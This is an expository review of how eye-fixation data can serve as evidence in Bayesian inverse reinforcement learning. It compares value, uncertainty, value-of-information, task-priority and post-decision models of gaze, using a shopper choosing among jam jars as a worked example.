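# What eye fixations reveal about reward: models of gaze as information sampling in inverse reinforcement learning

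## Fixations, rewards and Bayesian reward learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone wants from what they do. It produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for that person. The usual evidence is a record of actions, such as a driver's steering or a customer's purchases. An eye tracker adds a record of estimates of where the person is looking. Learning rewards from this record requires an observation model called the fixation likelihood, which gives the probability of each look given a possible reward function and the person's beliefs at the time. This model is hard to write down because people look at things for many reasons besides liking them.

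### How the eye samples a scene

People see fine detail only with the fovea, a region at the centre of the retina that covers roughly the central two degrees of the visual field. *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision* (Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz, 2020) describes how acuity and contrast sensitivity peak at the fovea and decline toward the periphery. In peripheral vision, people also misjudge where objects are and struggle to recognise an object that has others close beside it. On a crowded supermarket shelf, a shopper can tell from the corner of her eye that there are jars and roughly what colour they are, but she has to point the fovea at a label to read it.

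She does this with a saccade, a fast movement of the eyes from one resting place to the next. People make about three saccades a second, according to *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, and each generally lasts 20 to 50 milliseconds, during which they take in almost nothing useful. Between saccades, gaze rests on one place in a fixation, which typically lasts 100 to 500 milliseconds. *Current foveal inspection and previous peripheral preview influence subsequent eye movement decisions* explains that during a fixation the viewer inspects one object with the fovea and also uses peripheral vision to pick the next target. So she chooses where to look next from a blurred preview and whatever she remembers or expects.

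Dwell time is the total time gaze has spent on an item, which may include several fixations. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, note that it is also called looking time, total fixation time and glance duration, and that the definitions can differ substantially. The analyst has to draw a boundary around each item and choose a rule for what counts as a fixation. For example, Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, gave each object a distinct colour and counted a fixation when one object's colour filled most of a 100-pixel-radius circle around the gaze point for more than 100 milliseconds. Different thresholds would have produced somewhat different data.

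People can also know more than their recorded fixations show, because peripheral vision is useful despite being poor at detail. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024) describes classic experiments in which blocking peripheral vision hampered figure skaters and slalom skiers more than blocking central vision did. A shopper who never fixates a jar may still have noticed it and ruled it out.

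### Inverse reinforcement learning in its Bayesian form

IRL researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Given a reward function R, each action in each state has a value Q(s,a), which is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. In IRL, R is unknown, and the learner must infer it from the states and actions it observes.

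Usually many reward functions fit. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drew a four-state example in which the same behaviour makes sense whether the high reward lies in one state or in either of two others. Their answer was to keep a probability distribution over reward functions and update it by Bayes' rule. If D stands for the observed behaviour, then

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

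where P(R) is the prior, the learner's distribution before seeing anything, and P(R | D) is the posterior. The term in the middle is the likelihood, and it needs a theory of how people act. The standard one is a softmax, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, R) = exp(c Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(c Q(s,b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions b available to the person in state s. The learner multiplies this expression over every state-action pair in a record to get the likelihood of the whole record. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this the standard model nearly two decades later.

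The number c is the inverse temperature. Ramachandran and Amir write it as α, and *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) writes it as β; both describe it as the learner's confidence that the person picks good actions. For example, a shopper might choose between two jars, one of which is worth one unit more to her. With c = 0 she picks the better jar half the time, however much more it is worth. With c = 1 she picks it 73 per cent of the time, and with c = 5, more than 99 per cent. A learner who doesn't know which jar is better can start by giving equal probability to "jar A is worth one unit more" and "jar B is worth one unit more". If the shopper buys A once, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.73 with c = 1, and three purchases raise it to 0.95. With c = 0 it stays at 0.5 however many times she buys A. With c = 5 a single purchase raises it above 0.99, even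 if she picked up the wrong jar by mistake. Doubling every reward while halving c leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so choices alone do not determine the unit in which the learner measures reward.

This approach tolerates mistakes by the person and can use partial or fragmented data, as *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes. But it requires a lot of computation. The learner can rarely calculate the posterior exactly, so it draws samples, and in the basic algorithm it must solve the decision process again for each reward function it tries.

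Two of Ramachandran and Amir's assumptions are especially important when the data include gaze. The first is that the person is maximising reward and not, for example, exploring the environment. The second is that the person's policy does not change with what they have observed. A shopper looking around a shelf is exploring almost by definition, and where she looks next depends on what she has just seen. Making her beliefs part of the state can repair the second assumption, but the learner cannot observe those beliefs directly and has to infer them as well as the reward.

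### Why gaze attracts reward learners

The simplest attraction is quantity. A purchase is one data point, while the minute of browsing before it contains well over a hundred fixations. Intoy, Mostofi and Rucci (2021), in *Fast and nonuniform dynamics of perisaccadic vision in the central fovea*, remark that people shift their gaze more often than their hearts beat. (Successive fixations depend on one another, so a hundred of them carry less evidence than a hundred separate purchases would.)

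Gaze also tends to come before action. In the tasks that *Just-in-time* examines, the fixations that guide a movement fall just before it starts, but other fixations come much earlier. In *Look-ahead fixations during visuomotor behavior*, Sullivan, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) recorded people putting up a camping tent and identified the looks that concerned later parts of the job. About a third of these came within 10 seconds before the person handled the object, and three quarters within 100 seconds. A system that could interpret such looks might predict what someone was going to do well in advance. How far gaze leads can vary, though. According to *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception*, when people intercept a moving target, their gaze may run ahead of it in stable conditions and stay closer to it under uncertainty.

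Gaze can help a reward learner distinguish between goals that an action leaves ambiguous. Saran and colleagues, who later added gaze to a Bayesian reward learner, asked people to place a ladle either to the left of a red plate or to the right of a yellow bowl. The plate and bowl were side by side with a gap between them, and both instructions put the ladle in the gap. That placement is equally probable under the two corresponding reward functions, so a learner given only the final placement ends with the same odds between them as in its prior. If people look more at the object named in their instruction, the learner can use their fixations to tell the two goals apart.

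In the notation above, and holding the person's beliefs fixed, the learner gains one more factor:

P(R | actions, fixations) ∝ P(actions | R, beliefs) × P(fixations | R, beliefs) × P(R)

This form makes the simplifying assumption that actions and fixations are independent given the reward function and the beliefs. The new factor is the fixation likelihood. What it should look like is fairly easy to guess in the ladle example, because the instruction names the object that matters, but most of the time the person has not been given an instruction.

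### The shopper and the unfamiliar jar

Suppose a shopper wears glasses fitted with an eye tracker and a software assistant that learns her tastes. She glances for half a second at the jam she always buys, then looks for four seconds at a jar that is new to her. She may be looking longer because she likes the look of the new jar, or because she is finding out what it is.

What the assistant infers from the four-second look depends on its fixation likelihood. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 that she would enjoy the jam. If it assumes that long looks are three times as probable for things people like as for things they don't, the probability rises to 0.75, and it may start recommending the jar. If it assumes that long looks are a sign of unfamiliarity and are equally probable whether or not she would enjoy the jam, the probability stays at 0.5, and it learns only that the jar is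 new to her. She may also have already decided to buy the jar and be looking at it before reaching for it.

Hooge and colleagues discuss this difficulty in general terms. They call it intuitive that people gaze longer at what they appreciate, and some studies find more and longer fixations on attractive things. But people also look longer when the visual task is harder, because the contrast is low, the scene is cluttered or the content is difficult to understand. People could look longer at an unfamiliar label in small type for any of those reasons.

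The value of an item is how good it would be for the shopper to have it. She may not know this value herself, but she has a belief about it, with a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is her uncertainty about the item, which is distinct from the assistant's uncertainty about her. *Proactive Information Sampling in Value-Based Decision-Making* models a person who takes noisy samples of evidence about two items, updates a belief about the value of each, and either chooses or decides where to look next.

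Expected information gain is how much she can expect one more look to reduce her uncertainty. *Active sensing in the categorization of visual patterns* calculates this for people categorising a partly hidden image, measuring uncertainty by entropy instead of spread. The best place to look is one where the viewer cannot predict what will appear, but could predict it confidently if they knew the category. Both conditions are necessary. For example, a label in a script she cannot read is unpredictable in its details, but would tell her nothing about the jam.

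The item with the higher value can have the lower expected information gain. *Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand* (Rischall, Hunter and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to predict the total cost of a hotel and a hire car for a holiday, but has time to check only one price. Suppose the hotel costs about 600, give or take 10, and the car about 200, give or take 80. Checking the hotel leaves the total uncertain by 80, while checking the car leaves it uncertain by 10. She should therefore check the car, regardless of which item costs more.

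The value of information, by contrast, is how much one more look is expected to improve a later decision, in units of reward. Suppose the usual jam is worth 6 to the shopper, and the new one is worth either 3 or 8 with equal probability. Without looking, she should take the usual jam and get 6. If a look would reveal the new jam's value, she gets 8 half the time and 6 otherwise, which averages 7, so the look is worth 1. Now suppose the new jam is worth either 0 or 5. Her uncertainty is just as large and a look would remove just as much of it, but the look is worth nothing because she would buy the usual jam either way.

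Information of this last kind, which cannot change any payoff she will receive, is non-instrumental. Instrumental information can improve what she does next; *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* (Embrey, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives restaurant reviews and route maps as examples. Non-instrumental information matters to a reward learner because people do not ignore it. In studies cited by *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions*, some people paid money, made physical efforts or put up with pain to learn an outcome early when they could do nothing about it. A shopper may therefore study a jar she has no prospect of buying. An assistant that explained her gaze only by the value of information for her choice would have to treat that look as a sign that she was considering the jar.

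Neuroscientists who study gaze usually list three things that drive it. The first is learned reward association. After long experience of something good, a person looks at it automatically, even when it is irrelevant to the task. The second is the payoff of the task itself, which draws gaze to whatever the person needs to see to do it, such as obstacles on a path they are walking. The third, and least understood, is expected information. The three often coincide, since reducing uncertainty about a task usually helps a person gain reward from it. If the unfamiliar jar had the same red lid as the shopper's favourite jam, and jam was on her list, all three would draw her eyes to it, and the assistant could not tell from the length of her look how much each had contributed.

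## Six probability models of where a person looks

To use the shopper's gaze, the assistant needs a rule that takes her beliefs about the jars and gives the probability that her next fixation will land on each one. Six such rules cover most of what researchers have proposed. Five of them share a form, in which each item gets a score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next fixation on i) = exp(b × score_i) / Σ_j exp(b × score_j)

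Here b is the inverse temperature for looks, as c was for choices. The larger b is, the more reliably she looks at the item with the highest score.

The scores depend on her belief state, which holds a mean m and a standard deviation s for the worth of each item. Suppose three jars are in front of her. Jar A is the jam she always buys, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Jar B is a new flavour from a maker she knows, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Jar C is a pickle she expects not to like much but knows little about, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

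### Looking at what is valued

In the value model, the score is the mean, m. She tends to look at good things, however much she still has to learn about them, so she will most probably look at A next.

The model works only if she has some idea of an item's worth before she looks at it. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, point out that an item's true worth cannot guide her gaze before she knows it. An estimate can still draw her eyes to the item, and she might get one from memory or peripheral vision.

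The model has two versions, which make different predictions when the task is to pick the worse item. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* describes an experiment in which people chose the item they liked more in one condition and the item they liked less in another. In the first version, high value always attracts gaze, so people should look more at the better item in both conditions. In the second, gaze goes to whatever fits the current goal, so people should look more at the worse item when asked for it, and the score becomes −m. If the second version is right, a shopper deciding which jar to put back would look longest at the one she wants least, and an assistant using the first version would wrongly infer that she likes it.

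### Looking at what is uncertain

In the uncertainty model the score is the expected information gain from one more look. Suppose each look gives her a noisy signal of the item's worth, and the noise has standard deviation n. Statisticians measure the precision of a belief by 1/s², and with Gaussian beliefs and Gaussian noise the precisions add, so that after one look her precision is 1/s² + 1/n². The entropy of a Gaussian belief is 0.5 ln(2πe s²). Subtracting the entropy after the look from the entropy before it leaves

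expected information gain = 0.5 ln(1 + s²/n²)

If n = 1, a look at A gives 0.02 nats (natural-log units of information), a look at B gives 0.35 and a look at C gives 0.80. The formula doesn't depend on the mean, so she looks at C because she knows least about it, even though she expects to like it least.

A modeller also has to decide what the person is uncertain about. In *An information maximization model of eye movements* (2005), the viewer is uncertain about the picture itself. She reconstructs a detailed image from a series of fixations, allowing for the loss of resolution away from the fovea, and next looks wherever will most reduce her uncertainty about the image. Under this model, a finely patterned lid would attract the shopper's gaze even if she knew how the jam tasted. The formula above concerns uncertainty about worth instead, and it can apply to things she has already recognised.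 Callaway and colleagues suppose that when someone considers a familiar snack, the signals come from memory or imagination, and that what she is looking at is a good guide to what she is thinking about.

### Looking where it could change the choice

The value-of-information model takes account of the purchase that follows. Suppose the shopper could learn exactly what B is worth to her. Call that worth u, and let r be the mean of the best rival, which is A's 5. If u turns out to be below r, she buys A, as she would have done anyway, and has gained nothing. If u is above r, she switches to B and gains u − r. The value of learning u is therefore the average of u − r over the cases in which she switches, counting the other cases as zero:

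∫ (u − r) p(u) du, taken from r upwards

It is easier to evaluate this in standard deviations. Let z = (r − m)/s be the gap to the rival and x = (u − m)/s the surprise, so that u − r = s(x − z). The integral becomes

s ∫ (x − z) phi(x) dx, taken from z upwards = s[phi(z) − z(1 − Phi(z))]

Here phi is the standard normal density and Phi(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The first term comes from the integral of x phi(x) from z to infinity, which equals phi(z). The second comes from the probability of a surprise larger than z, which is 1 − Phi(z).

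She currently prefers jar A, so learning A's exact worth helps her only if A turns out to be worse than B. The normal curve is symmetrical, so the same formula applies, with z as the distance from A down to B divided by A's standard deviation.

For jar A, z is 1/0.2 = 5, and the value of learning its worth is about one hundred-millionth of a unit of reward. For B, z is 1, and the value is 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083. For C, z is 4/2 = 2, and the value is 2 × (0.0540 − 0.0455) = 0.017. She should look at B because it has the highest value. C is twice as uncertain as B, but it would have to beat her expectations by two standard deviations to match A. She will probably buy A, but looking at it has almost no value because nothing she could plausibly learn about it would change her choice.

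The same expression appears in other problems where someone must decide what to test next. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) calls it the knowledge gradient and uses it to choose among experiments. The paper shows that a less promising experiment can be just as worth running if its result is uncertain enough.

With only two items, the gap is the same whichever one she considers. Because the formula's value increases with s, the value-of-information model ranks the two items exactly as the uncertainty model does. The models can still differ on when she should stop looking, but they can differ on where she should look only if there are at least three items.

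Real looks are noisy and take time. The change in her mean after one noisy look has standard deviation s²/√(s² + n²), and substituting this for s gives the value of taking a single look and then buying immediately. With n = 1, this value is 0.025 for B and 0.008 for C. With n = 3, the value for B falls to 0.00007 because one look is very unlikely to change her choice. Learning B's worth exactly would still be worth 0.083, so a shopper who considered only her next look would stop looking too early.

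Callaway and colleagues therefore score each look by the improvement it brings if she goes on looking sensibly afterwards, minus a penalty for the time and effort of that look and the later ones. Moving to a different item adds a further penalty. Stopping to choose scores zero, so she should stop once every look scores below zero. If the penalty for finding out about a jar were 0.03, B would be worth investigating and C would not. In this model, non-instrumental information only lowers the score.

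### Mixtures of value and uncertainty

A modeller who suspects that both value and uncertainty matter can put both in the score and let the data set the weights. With b absorbed into them, the rule is

P(next fixation on i) ∝ exp(b_v × m_i + b_u × s_i)

*Dynamic prefrontal coupling coordinates adaptive decision-making* defines three rules, one with only the first term, one with only the second and one with both. The rules describe choices among gambling options whose payoffs people learn by trying them. When the rule with both terms is applied to gaze, setting b_u to zero gives the value model, and setting b_v to zero gives a form of the uncertainty model that uses the standard deviation in place of information gain.

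On the three jars, the mixture can match the value-of-information model. B scores highest whenever b_u is between 1.25 and 3 times b_v, because B is second in both mean and uncertainty. The two models differ in how the other items affect the odds between two looks. If A's mean rises from 5 to 9, the mixture's odds between looking at B and looking at C do not change, because they depend only on B and C. In the value-of-information model, both looks become nearly worthless, and C overtakes B because C is now four standard deviations below A and B is five. If looking takes more than a little effort, she should stop and buy A.

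People also look at things because they are bright or close to where their eyes already are. Further terms can represent this:

b_v × m_i + b_u × s_i + b_sal × salience_i + b_pos × position_i

*Look twice* shows what such terms might contain. Its model combines four maps: visual salience, how closely each place resembles the search target, which saccades are favoured given the last fixation's location, and which places the person has already visited. Salience doesn't indicate what the shopper wants, but it still affects where she looks. If the assistant's model left it out and she looked often at a jar with a shiny lid, the assistant would have to explain those looks by value or uncertainty.

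### Looking according to the task

In many activities people keep track of several things at once, and some matter more than others. The fifth model multiplies uncertainty by the priority of the task it concerns:

score_i = w_i × s_i

where s is now the uncertainty about whatever the person must monitor at place i, and w is how much it matters to get that thing right. The uncertainty usually grows while the person looks elsewhere.

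Suppose the shopper has a toddler standing in the trolley. She gives the child's safety a weight of 5 and the label she is reading a weight of 1, and her uncertainty about the label is 2. Just after a glance at the child, her uncertainty about the child is 0.2, so the child's score is 1, the label's is 2, and she reads. If her uncertainty about the child grows by 0.1 a second and we ignore what she learns from the label, the scores are level after two seconds, and soon afterwards she looks up. An observer can infer from her glances that the child matters more to her than the jam, because the glances depend on the weights, which come from her reward function. The three jars all serve one purchase and would have equal weights, so for them this model also favours C.

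*Modeling eye movement in dynamic interactive tasks for maximizing situation awareness* treats gaze among the areas of a display as a Markov decision process. Each area receives new information at its own rate. A reward function defines good monitoring, and the model finds the best next look in each of 32 possible states by backward induction, working from the last decision to the first. A person following such a policy may look at one place partly because of where she will need to look afterwards.

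### Looking at what is already chosen

In the post-decision model, gaze is a consequence of the choice. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) describes a version for two items. The person weighs up the items and privately commits to one. Her gaze does not affect this decision, and when she makes it she is equally likely to be looking at either item. After a delay that averages 0.35 seconds in the paper's simulations, her eyes move to the chosen item if they are not already there, and they stay until she presses a key to report her choice. The key press usually comes after the eye movement, so the last item she looks at is usually the one she picks.

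For N items, this can be written as

P(gaze on the chosen item at time t) = q(t) + (1 − q(t))/N

where q(t) is the probability that by time t she has both committed and moved her eyes. With two items and q = 0.6, she is looking at the chosen one with probability 0.8. The second term assumes that she spreads her looks evenly beforehand. That is a modelling convenience, since the model makes no definite prediction about gaze before commitment.

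The reward function affects this likelihood only through the choice. An assistant that already knows which jar she bought learns nothing more about which one she prefers from her looking at it last. The looks would help if the purchase were not recorded, for example because someone called her away before she could reach for the jar. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* contrasts the value model with this account, raising the possibility that people look longer at high-value options only because they are more likely to choose them.

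The table gives the probability of the next look under each model, with settings chosen to make the differences easy to see.

| Model | Settings | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | b = 1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Uncertainty | b = 5, n = 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Value of information | b = 50, jar's worth learned exactly, no costs | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Mixture | b_v = 1, b_u = 2 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
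| Task priority | equal weights, b = 5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Post-decision, before commitment | even spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Post-decision, after the shift | she has chosen A | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The value-of-information model needs a large b because its scores are small fractions of a unit of reward. With b = 1, it would give each jar a probability of about a third.

### Each look changes the next one

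The table gives the probabilities for one look, and they change as she learns. She looked at C because she knew little about it, and after looking she knows more. For a record of twenty looks, raising these probabilities to the twentieth power would wrongly assume that she drew each look from the same distribution.

Researchers who model whole sequences of fixations, or scanpaths, handle this with the chain rule of probability. The probability of the sequence is a product in which each factor depends on everything before it:

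P(f_1, …, f_k) = P(f_1) × P(f_2 | f_1) × … × P(f_k | f_1, …, f_(k−1))

*State-of-the-Art in Human Scanpath Prediction* (2021) treats each fixation as a decision to move the eyes from one place to another, and compares models by how well they predict each fixation from the ones before it. In *DeepGaze III*, Kümmerer, Bethge and Wallis (2022) use a neural network to predict the next fixation on a photograph from the photograph's contents and the most recent fixations.

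For example, if she follows the uncertainty model with n = 1 and always makes the most informative look, she looks first at jar C, where the expected gain is 0.80. That look reduces the variance of her belief about C from 4 to 0.8, so the expected gain from a second look there is only 0.29. The expected gain from B is 0.35, so she looks there next. Another look at B would then bring only 0.20, so she returns to C. Her gaze goes back and forth between the two jars, but a learner that kept using her starting beliefs would expect her to look at C nearly every time.

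A learner can calculate such a product from a recording by running the model along the observed path. *Likelihood-based Parameter Estimation and Comparison of Dynamical Cognitive Models* (2016) does this for SceneWalk, a model of how people look at pictures. SceneWalk keeps a continuously changing map of activation over the picture, which gives the probability of fixating each place next. At each step, the program records the probability of the place where the person looked, then moves the model's fixation there, even if the model favored another place. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole scanpath in one run through the recording.

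Reward learning is complicated here because the eye tracker records where the shopper looked but not what she learned there. After a signal, her new mean is an average of the old mean and the signal, weighted by their precisions. Suppose she looks at B, with n = 1, and the label gives her a signal of 3. Her mean for B falls to 3.5 and its standard deviation to 0.71. The value of learning B's worth then drops from 0.083 to 0.004, and C becomes the better place to look. If the signal is 5, her mean for B rises to 4.5, the value of learning B's worth rises to 0.10, and she should look at B again.

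The learner must therefore average over the signals she might have received:

P(f_1, …, f_k | R) = average over signals, given R, of the product of P(f_i | belief state before look i)

This average also depends on the reward function. If B is really worth 7 to her, she is more likely to get high signals and look again, whereas if it is worth 1, she will probably look away and not come back. In the value-of-information model, fixations are evidence about reward mainly because what people find when they look affects where they look next.

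The uncertainty model is an exception. With Gaussian beliefs, the reduction in uncertainty from a look does not depend on the signal, so the learner can work out every s from the sequence of fixations alone. If the starting uncertainties and the noise do not depend on the reward function, a scanpath has the same probability under every reward function, and the fixations do not change the learner's beliefs about reward.

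### Attention as foraging

The models so far predict where a person looks next, but not how long she stays there. In *Attention as foraging for information and value*, Manohar and Husain (2013) approach this question by comparing a person looking around with an animal looking for food. An animal in a berry patch picks more slowly as the berries run out, and at some point it does better to leave even though some remain. According to the marginal value theorem, which Charnov developed for animals, it should leave when its rate of intake in the patch falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time.

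Manohar and Husain apply this to a fixation. Information I about the thing under the fovea grows in proportion to what is still unknown:

k_1 dI/dt = I_max − I

where I_max is all there is to learn and k_1 sets how slowly she learns it. The rate of gain is highest at the start of a look and declines exponentially. She should move on when it drops below the average rate for the task. If she starts with I_0 already known and the average rate is ρ, solving the equation gives a leaving time of

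t = k_1 ln[(I_max − I_0) / (k_1 ρ)]

For example, let k_1 be 0.3 seconds, I_max 1 unit and ρ 1 unit per second. She looks for 0.36 seconds at an item she knows nothing about, and 0.15 seconds at one she half knows. How long she looks also depends on the rest of the shelf. If it offers little information, ρ is lower and she stays longer on every item.

Once she looks away, what she has learned fades at a rate proportional to how much she still has, or k_2 dI/dt = −I, which gives her a reason to look back. Return visits should go to places she saw longer ago and should be shorter than first visits. An item should need fewer return visits if her first visit to it was long. Belief updating in Callaway and colleagues' model includes no forgetting, so a second visit to an item in that model has to result from a change in how the options compare.

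The foraging account also needs a rule for where to look next. In Manohar and Husain's experiment, people chose between two gambles, each with a stake and a probability of winning or losing it. The four numbers were displayed so small that people had to fixate each one to read it. The expected value of a gamble with stake S and probability P of winning is S(2P − 1). A person who reads the stake first learns nothing about whether the gamble is good, because she could win or lose that amount, but the stake determines how much she will learn from the probability. The expected value can be anywhere from −£90 to £90 if the stake is £90, but only from −£10 to £10 if it is £10. Manohar and Husain measure the information in a number by how far reading it would shift her distribution over the gamble's expected value (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after), averaged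 over the numbers she might find. By this measure, she should learn more from a gamble's probability after reading a high stake than after reading a low one.

They suggest that gaze maximises a weighted sum of information and expected value, with weights that change as the decision proceeds. In its simplest form the score is

α(t) × information gain_i + (1 − α(t)) × expected value_i

with α starting near 1 and falling towards 0. This is the mixture model with weights that depend on time. Early on, the person looks for information, and as there is less left to find, the better option draws her gaze. She then makes the choice itself as a forager would, by deciding at each fixation whether to accept what she is looking at or keep searching. If that is right, the assistant should read a look differently depending on when it occurs, and a long look at a jar in the first second would be weaker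 evidence of liking than the same look just before she reaches out.

### What the learner has to represent

An assistant that uses the value model needs only a value for each jar and the number b, while one that uses the value-of-information model has to represent much more about the shopper, none of which it can observe directly.

The model needs the shopper's prior, meaning what she believed about jams like these before she looked. Callaway and colleagues allow the prior to be wrong, since people in an experiment may not know how good the items on offer are. Suppose she expects jams to be worth 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, but the jams in this shop are all worth 5. With n = 1, one look at a jar raises her estimate of its value to 4 on average, while her estimates for jars she has not looked at stay at 3. She will then tend to buy a jam she has looked at, even if she chose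 at random where to look.

The assistant also needs values for the noise in a look and for the costs of looking and switching. A high switching cost makes her stay longer on each jar, so a four-second look might mean only that the next jar is far along the shelf. She may also get some information from jars in her peripheral vision. *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* (Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch, 2021) allows for this by making signals from the unattended item noisier than those from the attended one. Finally, the assistant must convert time into evidence. Callaway and colleagues assume one signal every 100 milliseconds and count consecutive signals from the same item as one fixation, so a 400-millisecond look delivers four signals.

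All this makes the best policy hard to compute. The belief state for N items has 2N + 1 parts: a mean and a precision for each item, and a record of which item she looked at last. For two items, Jang and colleagues could find the best policy almost exactly by dynamic programming, which works out the best action in every belief state on a grid. A grid with 50 points in each dimension has about 6 million cells for the means and precisions of two items, and more than 15 billion for three.

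Callaway and colleagues therefore approximate the value of each look as a weighted combination of three quantities that are easier to compute: the value of one more signal from an item, the value of learning that item's worth exactly, and the value of learning every item's worth exactly. The true value lies between the first and the third. They then search for weights that perform well in simulated decisions and keep the 80 best policies, because many different weights perform almost equally well.

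This still doesn't produce a formula for the likelihood, so they estimate it by simulation. For each set of items, they simulate 50,000 decisions and reduce each one to four statistics: which item the person chose, how many fixations she made, how long she looked in total and how she divided that time among the items. The likelihood of a real decision is roughly the share of simulated ones that resemble it. They do this for 70,000 settings of the model's parameters. Reducing decisions to four statistics makes the problem manageable but discards the order of the fixations.

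Their simulations could also start from known values, because the people in their data had already rated every item. A reward learner such as the assistant wouldn't have these ratings, so it would have to try different values to see which fit. With three items and a ten-point scale there are 220 possible sets of ratings, and running 50,000 simulations of each makes 11 million for one setting of the parameters. But the learner can use the same policy for every reward function it tries, because the shopper acts on her beliefs and not on the true values. In ordinary Bayesian IRL it would have to find a new policy each time.

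Another way to reduce the computation is to run the simulations in advance. In *Inverting cognitive models with machine learning to infer preferences from fixations*, Russek, Callaway and Griffiths use a cognitive model to generate fixations for simulated people with known preferences, and train a neural network to infer the preferences from the fixations. Once trained, the network can estimate a new person's preferences without running the simulations again. But if the assumed prior or look noise were wrong for that person, someone would have to generate new data and retrain the network.

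## Experiments that vary value and uncertainty separately

Recordings of ordinary behaviour make it hard to tell whether value or uncertainty drew a shopper's gaze, because the two are often correlated. If she knows least about the jars she likes best, the value model and the uncertainty model predict the same looks. Often the correlation is negative, because people keep buying what they like and so become less uncertain about it. Experimenters avoid this problem by using unfamiliar objects, such as coloured rings or abstract patterns, and teaching people or monkeys what reward each one brings. They can then give two objects the same average payoff but make one of them unpredictable, or estimate after every trial what the person believes about each object and how firmly.

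### Learning about payoffs and learning about shocks

In a multi-armed bandit task, a person chooses repeatedly among several options and learns what each one pays by trying it. In *Uncertainty in learning, choice and visual fixation*, Stojić, Orquin and colleagues (2020) recorded people's gaze during such a task and modelled their learning with an approximate Kalman filter. In its simplest form, the filter updates m and s after each payoff by the same precision-weighted rule as the uncertainty model, except that n is now the standard deviation of an option's payoffs around their average. Suppose someone estimates that an option pays 5, with an uncertainty of 2, and n is 1. If the option pays 10, her estimate rises to 9 and her uncertainty falls to 0.89. The options she did not try keep the same m and s. The filter therefore gives a value and an uncertainty for every option just before each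 choice, and the experimenter can compare both with where she looks.

Both quantities influenced what people looked at before choosing and what they chose. The looking itself also influenced the choice. Once the payoff appeared, the absolute prediction error (the size of the gap between the payoff and the expected value m) determined how long people looked at the payoff. The person in the example would look longer at a payoff of 10 than at a payoff of 6. Walker et al. likewise found that uncertainty affected exploration in both attention and choice in a two-armed bandit task with cues that could help people predict the payoffs.

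A bandit task doesn't fully separate value from uncertainty, because people choose the more rewarding options more often and so become surer of them. Wise, Michely and colleagues (2019), in *A computational account of threat-related attentional bias*, avoided this problem by showing people the outcome of every option on every trial. Participants saw two images side by side, each with its own probability of bringing a mild electric shock. One probability stayed fixed during a block of 40 trials and the other changed. On each trial, people rated how likely each image was to bring a shock, then saw both images again for one or two seconds while the researchers measured how they divided their looking time between them. They then learned which shocks were coming.

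They modelled each belief as a beta distribution, which summarises the evidence in two numbers: A for shocks and B for their absence. The expected shock probability is A/(A + B), and the variance of the belief is

AB / [(A + B)² (A + B + 1)]

When A and B are both 2, a person expects a shock half the time, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Raising both to 20 leaves that expectation unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to 0.08. Older evidence gradually loses weight in the model, so people never become completely sure. Across participants, the correlation between value and uncertainty averaged −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so the two were separated better in the group as a whole than in each individual.

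The study recruited 65 people and excluded 16, most of them because they lowered their estimate of the probability of a shock after receiving one. The gaze analysis left out two more who had hardly looked at the images. In that analysis, the coefficient was 0.13 for shock probability (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.17) and −0.004 for uncertainty (−0.04 to 0.03), and a model without uncertainty fitted the data better. The effect of shock probability was reliable but small. If the regression used the usual log-odds scale, a difference of one standard deviation in shock probability would change an even split of looking time to about 53 to 47.

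"Value" in this experiment means the probability of a shock, so people looked more at the image they had more reason to dislike. An assistant that assumed people look at what they like would wrongly infer from these recordings that they wanted the shocks. Reversing the sign of the value term would fix this, but in a task with rewards the assistant would then infer that people didn't want the rewards.

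Uncertainty affected gaze in the bandit task but not in the shock task, perhaps partly because of the threat of shock. Wise and colleagues suggest that people automatically orient towards danger, as rodents do when assessing risk, though they call this speculative. If this tendency is strong, it could hide a weaker effect of uncertainty.

The two measurements also came at different moments. In a bandit task people look before making a choice that determines which option they will learn about, so someone who is unsure of an option has a reason to consider trying it. In the shock task people had already given their ratings, had nothing to choose, and would see both outcomes whatever they did. Looking at an image during that interval gave them no information about whether a shock was coming.

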